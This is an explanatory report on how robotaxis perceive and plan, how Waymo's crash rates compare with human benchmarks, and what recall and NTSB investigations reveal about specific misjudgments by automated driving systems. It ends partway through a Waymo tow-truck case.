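# What the failures of driverless cars show about the uneven abilities of AI systems

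## How does a driverless car see the road, and what is a capability profile?

A driverless car carries sensors and software that do all of the driving within set conditions. Engineers call this combination an automated driving system. A robotaxi is a car for hire that runs on one. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. In February 2026 its 3,000 cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla began a pilot robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

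Robotaxis are more automated than the many private cars that offer driver assistance. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the levels of automation, from 0 to 5, defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but a human has to supervise it. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system needs no human but works only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but no company had deployed one as of July 2025.

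The average safety record of driverless cars looks good. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the company's rate of serious-injury crashes at less than a tenth of the human rate. But Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have also driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. To explain how a car with a good average record can fail in these ways, we need to know something about how it works.

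### Sensors

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's opening notice, the child came from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) quoted Waymo as saying that its system detected the child as soon as the child emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At 17 mph, a car travels about 7.6 metres a second, or about three quarters of a metre during each tenth of a second of delay.

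Three kinds of sensor contribute to a detection like that one. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres, to an object 15 metres away and back. Millions of such measurements give a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, by day or night. Cameras add details missing from the outline, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works in rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

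Each sensor has a weakness. Miller notes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that cameras work poorly in glare and darkness and do not measure distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing two viewpoints or successive frames. Rain and snow can block lidar's pulses, and radar gives a coarser picture. None of the three reliably detects a child who is wholly behind an SUV. Miller gives the example of a stopped car just over the crest of a hill. Lidar detects the car as soon as there is a line of sight, while a camera-only system needs slightly longer to work out how far away it is.

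Waymo therefore combines all three. Its sixth-generation design has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, with a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Tesla relies mainly on cameras, arguing that people drive with their eyes. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed, premade map of lane markings, kerbs, crosswalks and stop signs. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has objected that a car that depends on such a map will fail when the road changes. Waymo replies, in effect, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it treats the map as one more input beside the sensors and updates it continuously.

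### From detection to braking

The usual account of what happens next has three stages, and Waymo still describes its system to the public this way. Perception turns laser returns and pixels into objects, such as a pedestrian at a particular position moving at a particular speed. Prediction forecasts how each object will move, usually as several possible paths, since a child at the kerb may stop, turn back or keep running. Planning then chooses what the car does, down to its exact path and speed, which in Santa Monica meant braking hard.

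An error can occur at any of these stages. The software may miss the child, detect the child but wrongly predict that the child will wait, or predict correctly but brake too late. NHTSA is also asking whether the robotaxi was driving cautiously enough for a school zone before the child came into view, which is a question about planning. Using its own computer model, Waymo estimated an impact speed of about 14 mph for a human driver who was paying full attention. That estimate does not show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

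### What the system learns and what engineers write

The explanations of errors later in this report depend on which parts of this process are learned from data. To build a learned part, engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, on recorded examples. Training adjusts the values until the outputs come close to the right answers. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the resulting rule is whatever worked on the examples, and people may find it hard to tell what that rule is.

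Programmers wrote much more of the early systems by hand. A programmer might decide that the record for each vehicle should hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains why the industry moved away from this approach. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter. By 2021, the company reported using learned models in perception, prediction and planning (Waymo, 2021).

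Since then developers have merged the stages into fewer and larger models. Waymo's current design has three components. A fast one combines the sensor data into objects. A slower one, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, for example, this component can signal that the car should turn around. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Waymo trains the whole system "end to end", meaning that an error in the final output leads to adjustments in every stage back to the processing of the sensor data. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as a single network that runs from camera images to driving commands.

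Merging the components makes the cause of a mistake harder to establish, because engineers can no longer check a separate perception output to see whether the system registered the child. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company's older modular software was much easier to debug. Waymo gives this difficulty as a reason for keeping its components distinct.

Engineers still choose the sensors, how the system is divided into components, the training examples and the behaviour that training rewards. Waymo has also added a separate layer of software that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This layer is the closest thing in the current design to a written rulebook, but Waymo describes it as AI-based too, so it is partly learned and partly written. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that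 grades the driving from one underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could in principle appear in all three and go unnoticed in testing.

### Operating domain and remote assistance

An automated driving system works only within its operating domain (formally, its "operational design domain"), which is the roads, weather and speeds in which it is allowed to drive. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, also mentions time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A system's domain can change. Waymo's included freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving because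 its cars kept entering work zones, and Waymo then left freeways in every market, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An average crash rate therefore applies only to the domain in place when the cars drove the miles being counted.

Inside the domain, a car that cannot resolve a situation may request remote assistance. A human elsewhere looks at the scene and gives advice, but the car keeps driving itself, and Waymo says its software can reject the advice. Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The signal takes 150 to 250 milliseconds to travel one way, and the human then needs time to assess the scene, so remote assistance is too slow when a child runs into the road. It can help with less urgent questions, such as whether a bus is loading passengers.

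Outsiders don't know how much the cars depend on this help. In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all seven declined to disclose it, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla added that its staff can go beyond advice and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Remote staff may therefore be responsible for part of a good driving record.

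### The two federal agencies

NHTSA writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. It does not approve cars before they go on sale; NHTSA explains that manufacturers certify for themselves that they meet the standards. Most of those standards assume a human driver and concern equipment such as brakes and mirrors. The agency began defining "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, only in 2026. For now, it acts mainly after a problem has occurred. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes in which automation was in use within the preceding 30 seconds, and NHTSA (2016) had already said that a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk. A company that finds such a defect in its software files a recall, but it can usually fix the defect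 with an update, without bringing cars to a garage.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes itself as an independent agency that determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends ways to prevent the next one. It has no authority to regulate the transport industry, so its influence depends on the quality of its findings. NTSB is investigating the Santa Monica crash to establish why it happened, while NHTSA is investigating to decide whether the system has a defect. The states keep control of licensing and traffic law, so California could act on freeways by itself.

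### Capability profiles and unhumanlike errors

A capability profile lists a system's performance on each task instead of giving one average. For example, the invented figures below are the number of mistakes two drivers make in every 10,000 encounters with each situation.

| Situation | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 9 | 1 |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 8 | 1 |
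| Last hour of a long night drive | 10 | 1 |
| Water across the road | 2 | 12 |
| Truck under tow, facing backwards | 1 | 15 |
| **Average, if all five are equally common** | **6** | **6** |

Driver A reacts slowly and gets tired but copes with odd sights, while Driver B reacts at once and never tires but has trouble with things that are merely strange. Each driver's average weights the mistake rate in each situation by how often that situation comes up, so the tie between them depends on the mix of situations. If water and towed trucks each made up 30 percent of encounters, and the other three situations shared the remaining 40 percent, A's average would fall to 4.5 and B's would rise to 8.5.

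The strange situations are rare on real roads, so an average hides failures in them. If a situation makes up one encounter in a million, a driver who gets it wrong every time raises an average of 6 by only 0.01.

Researchers have begun to draw up such profiles for AI systems in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring a system on ten cognitive faculties by comparison with a sample of people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for several AI systems and found similarly shaped profiles. Language was among the strengths, and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, was among the weaknesses. A profile is uneven, often called "jagged", when its strengths and weaknesses do not go together as they do in people.

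An unhumanlike error is one that an attentive, competent person would rarely make in the same situation. A crash that a drunk or distracted driver might have had can therefore still qualify. Hitting a child who runs out from behind an SUV probably does not, since attentive people do that too. Other cases are less clear than they look. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles also passed the bus. An error can look strange without being unhumanlike, so each recorded error of a driverless car has to be judged individually.

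What we can infer from a good driving record depends on how the driver's abilities are related. When a person has driven for years without a crash, we trust them in situations they haven't faced, because we know roughly which abilities go together in people. Nobody checks whether an experienced driver can recognise a flooded street. If a robotaxi's abilities are related differently, it may fail in unfamiliar ways, and we need a separate reason, beyond its good average record, to trust it in situations it hasn't been tested in.

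## How safe are robotaxis on average?

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough data for outsiders to estimate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so if a drunk driver hits a robotaxi at a red light and someone is hurt, the crash counts against Waymo.

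Percentages like these depend on the human benchmark, which is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on comparable roads.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates and state estimates of the miles people drove there. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's own rate counts its vehicles that crashed. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower number makes the fleet look about 70 percent worse than it is.

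Waymo then corrects the benchmark for crashes that people never report. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report all of theirs. Waymo therefore assumes that 100 injury crashes took place for every 68 in the police records. This national estimate could be wrong for a particular city, but even without the correction, which lowers the benchmark from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

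The last step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, they average 3.2 crashes per million miles. But a robotaxi fleet that does four fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 6.8. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo's cars drive there.

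### Three serious crashes against 58 expected

The 95 percent figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 crashes, or 94.8 percent, which implies that Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The percentages for each city imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

With so few events, luck could have changed the count a good deal. The usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would average λ crashes over a given distance, the chance of exactly k crashes is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The exact 95 percent interval contains every λ for which a count of 3 would not be surprisingly low or high. At its upper end, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

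e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 8.8.

The lower end is λ ≈ 0.6, where three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Even the upper end, 8.8 crashes, would be 85 percent below the expected 58.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the benchmark could also be wrong. But Waymo would have to have overestimated the human rate more than sixfold for the true figure to be as low as 8.8. The count of three could also be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

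Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where the benchmark implies 1.9, but human drivers would also have had none over the same distance about 15 percent of the time. In Los Angeles it had none when about ten were expected, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The reduction has grown slightly as miles have accumulated, from 92 percent in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles to 94 percent in its June report, which covers the period to the end of March (Waymo, 2026). The newer figure works out at 3 crashes, against 50 for human drivers. Between April and June, the fleet apparently had no serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about eight. That quarter may look worse later, because police reports on recent crashes are the most likely to be outstanding.

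### Differences between types of crash

Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type. The table leaves out some small categories.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
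| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis shows much the same pattern. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It also found a 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent, and no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, is a co-author.

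Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Without knowing which vehicle hit the other, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars are poor at judging the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The best evidence comes from a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles. In two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes serious enough for a police report, the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, but there were so few crashes that the uncertainty range for that figure just includes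 no difference. If the same 13-to-2 split held for the 88 injury crashes in the table, another driver hit the Waymo in about 76 of them.

Teoh and colleagues took these roles from the companies' own descriptions, and there is some reason to distrust the wording. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read such descriptions from every company that reports to NHTSA. In 26 of the crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main estimate and got a similar result. In the more serious front-to-rear crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

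A robotaxi can be to blame when someone hits it from behind, for instance if it brakes for no good reason. Teoh and colleagues looked at 53 front-to-rear crashes from all companies, some with a safety driver aboard. They judged that the automated vehicle was at least possibly the main contributor in 7, but it was the striking vehicle in only 3, so in at least 4 crashes it may have been mainly to blame even though it was the one hit. Most of the other crashes look like mistakes by the driver behind, which the car in front can do little about. The 48 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of a gap in Waymo's abilities. Nor can the rest of the table be read as a list of what the cars do well or badly, because it sorts crashes by how the vehicles met. A crash with a truck under tow would go into the same row as a crash with any other truck.

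### Estimates from outside Waymo

Teoh and colleagues also calculated an overall crash rate. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count, whereas Waymo added unreported crashes to the human count. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that 78 percent were ones a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. The remainder included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The Waymo rate was 68 percent lower for all crashes and 81 percent lower for injury crashes.

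The results varied between cities. Waymo's overall rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about the same, though Waymo's was based on just two crashes. The results also showed no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but that finding was based on only three crashes.

The choice of benchmark for human drivers matters a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues averaged over a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, which makes it the closer match. Even against the lower benchmark, which is harder to beat,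 Waymo had about three quarters fewer injury crashes in the city, although that figure is based on five crashes.

Liability insurance claims are closer to a judgment of fault than police reports are. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

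### Objections to the comparison

Some researchers remain unconvinced. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and lacked the raw data. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash and location data. Carol Flannagan, also at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that the company now drives enough miles for a direct comparison, and that consistent results across cities support its conclusions. The IIHS study, published after Liu's comment, partly answers his objection. But it still had to take the mileage from Waymo, and nobody outside the company can check that number as they can the crash reports.

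Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. He would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, just because fewer people are inside. Jang found that 66 percent of human drivers' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 28 percent for driverless vehicles and 44 percent for driverless vehicles with passengers. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between human drivers and driverless vehicles. But they cannot explain Waymo's whole record, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo had 82 percent fewer airbag crashes as well.

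Critics also object that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that nobody can calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are fair, but they leave open whether Waymo's cars crash less than a careful driver would. Comparing the cars with the average driver also shows little about how many unhumanlike errors they make.

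Waymo and human drivers also don't use exactly the same roads. Liu objected that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving out freeways only partly corrects for this difference. In the IIHS data, a fifth of the human crashes but none of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45 mph. Crashes should be less severe on slower roads, though dense city streets also tend to have more crashes. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, which may make its record look worse, since crashes are more common late at night. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes were in the dark, compared with 27 percent for people.

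Koopman's objection about software seems to me the hardest to answer with crash data. Waymo updates its software often, and an update could make the cars worse, so Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after each major one. Waymo pools data from all versions because smaller samples would give less certain results, and says that it tests every release before use. The pooled record is good evidence of how safe the fleet has been, but weaker evidence of how safe it will be with next month's software.

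There have been too few deaths to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for each death. Waymo does worse than people on those figures, but they compare a count of vehicles in fatal crashes with a count of deaths. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two. The Poisson interval for two events runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so neither comparison shows whether Waymo is safer. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions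 about deaths alone, and Koopman thinks it will need around 2 billion.

The reduction in injury crashes appears in police, airbag and insurance data. Together, these objections make its exact size uncertain, but none of them comes close to cancelling it.

### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Waymo's figures don't show how safe other companies' robotaxis are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla's service began after the period that IIHS studied. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes in that period that a person might have reported to the police, but IIHS classed none of them as driverless.

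The mix of crash types, which can be compared without knowing mileage, differed between companies. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that closed in 2024, had 41 such crashes while driverless. Teoh and colleagues classed 29 percent of them as side-on collisions, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. They considered the robotaxi a likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's crashes and 16 percent of Waymo's. The numbers are small and the two fleets drove in different places, but the differences are a reason not to assume that one company's record will hold for another.

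### Dangerous acts that hit nobody

These counts exclude cases where a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. They also exclude cases where a robotaxi stops so suddenly that two other cars collide, because Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its own vehicle. That rule is reasonable because police records also leave out uninvolved vehicles. The work-zone incidents that led California to restrict Waymo's freeway driving are missing too, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

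Crash rates are a poor measure of dangerous driving because most of it doesn't end in a crash. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer, calculates in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that human drivers have an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours of driving. He wants companies to report near misses and violent manoeuvres as well as crashes. If, to use an invented figure, one in 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus hit a child, a fleet could make a thousand such passes and still have a 90 percent chance of hitting no one.

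## Which objects and movements have driverless cars misjudged?

Crash rates don't show what a car's software concluded about something in its way, so this section uses recall reports and crash investigations. The six cases below all involve an error about what a thing was, where it was or how it would move. Each led to a recall or a federal investigation, so they show some of the kinds of error that occur but not how often they occur.

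Each misjudgment may have been a failure of perception, prediction or planning. The fault may have been in a model that learned from data or in something engineers chose, such as a rule, a threshold or a map. Companies rarely say publicly whether the fault was in a learned model or in an engineering choice.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and its human operator was looking away from the road. The system was at an earlier stage of development than the robotaxis in the crash figures, but few errors of this kind have such a complete public record.

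NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted objects' paths. It first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The class usually determined the object's goal, so the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's previously tracked positions to generate possible paths.

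If the class changed, however, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so they counted as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could project a path from her speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

It never did. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

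| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
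| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers about 7 metres, or roughly two lane widths, in 5.2 seconds. A record of the woman's positions over that time would have shown her moving steadily across the road. But the software erased the record each time it gave her a new label, and whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, it predicted one along the road.

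The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 43 mph, but held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it feared false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the software gave no alert when the pause began. By the end of the second, the car could not avoid the crash within Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

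The braking rules probably made a large difference. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a. From 43 mph (19.3 metres a second), the car needed 27 metres to stop at Uber's deceleration limit, but only 21 metres at the 9 metres per second squared that police calculated it could manage on that road. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit her even at that higher deceleration, but at about 19 mph.

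Volvo had also fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when a collision is unavoidable. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

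All three stages failed in Tempe. Perception never produced the right label, prediction restarted whenever the label changed, and planning delayed the brakes. NTSB does not establish why the labels changed so often, and a learned classifier may have been responsible. But engineers chose to discard the tracking history and delay braking, and other choices would have made the changing labels less dangerous. The situation was also ordinary. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, yet according to NTSB the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

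### The hidden half of a bus

Uber's software discarded useful information about where an object had been. A Cruise robotaxi made the opposite mistake in March 2023, hitting a bus in San Francisco after its software relied too heavily on something that was no longer in view.

The bus was articulated, with a front and a rear section joined by a flexible hinge. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward with the traffic and that the rear section would follow. The car therefore braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

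It often makes sense to predict the movement of something out of sight, such as a child who has walked behind a parked van and may come out the other side. In this case, though, the visible half of the bus was slowing down just ahead of the car, and that should have counted for more than a forecast about the hidden half.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former NHTSA safety adviser, gives a somewhat different account in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She writes that Cruise blamed a faulty model that estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that this model rejected correct lidar data. Neither detail appears in the recall report. Cummings treats the crash as an example of model drift, in which a learned model becomes less accurate because the world no longer matches its training data, for instance after a fleet moves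 to a city with different buses. But Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, 2023, which suggests that the cause was a change in the software rather than in the buses.

Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash and concluded that the error would not recur. It called the fault a prediction error but did not disclose whether a learned model or a hand-written rule caused it.

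### A pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She was severely injured. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and released the firm's analysis with much of the detail about Cruise's software blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

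The robotaxi's software correctly classified and tracked the pedestrian for about 35 seconds before any car hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them. But when planning the robotaxi's route, the software checked only whether either of them would cross it. It did not account for the possibility that the other car might hit her, or for where she might end up if it did.

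After the first impact, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, about 21 feet ahead of the point of contact. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that instant would have avoided contact. The command came about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object in the lane. The robotaxi was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

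Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) places more emphasis on the missed half second, since companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust driverless cars. Koopman also points out that the robotaxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but Koopman still considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rules on approaching people in crosswalks.

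The dragging resulted from a separate error about where she was. At impact, the car's body hid all of her except one raised leg from the relevant lidar sensors. The collision software relied on inaccurate tracking data, which placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. Cruise had programmed a milder response for side collisions, in which the car pulled over into the outermost lane instead of staying where it was. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop.

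The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped when a mismatch in how far its wheels had turned triggered a fault mode. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then, and Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval before setting off again.

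The Cruise car dragged the woman because its software misjudged where she was. The software also failed to identify her as a person, which resembles the failure in Tempe, but Exponent's analysis rules that out as the reason for the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the missing label did not change what the car did next.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 systems. The remedy was an update to the collision software that would have kept the car still. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven.

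Perception failed first, by tracking a position incorrectly. A planning rule chosen by engineers and a labelling error in the map then turned that mistake into a dangerous manoeuvre. Exponent did not establish whether a learned model caused the tracking error. It did describe Cruise's prediction software as a deep-learning model, so it is also plausible that a learned model was at fault in the bus crash six months earlier.

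### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

A vehicle under tow poses a similar problem to an articulated bus, since the movement of one part depends on the other. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was improperly driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane on the right. A Waymo robotaxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and neither injured anyone.

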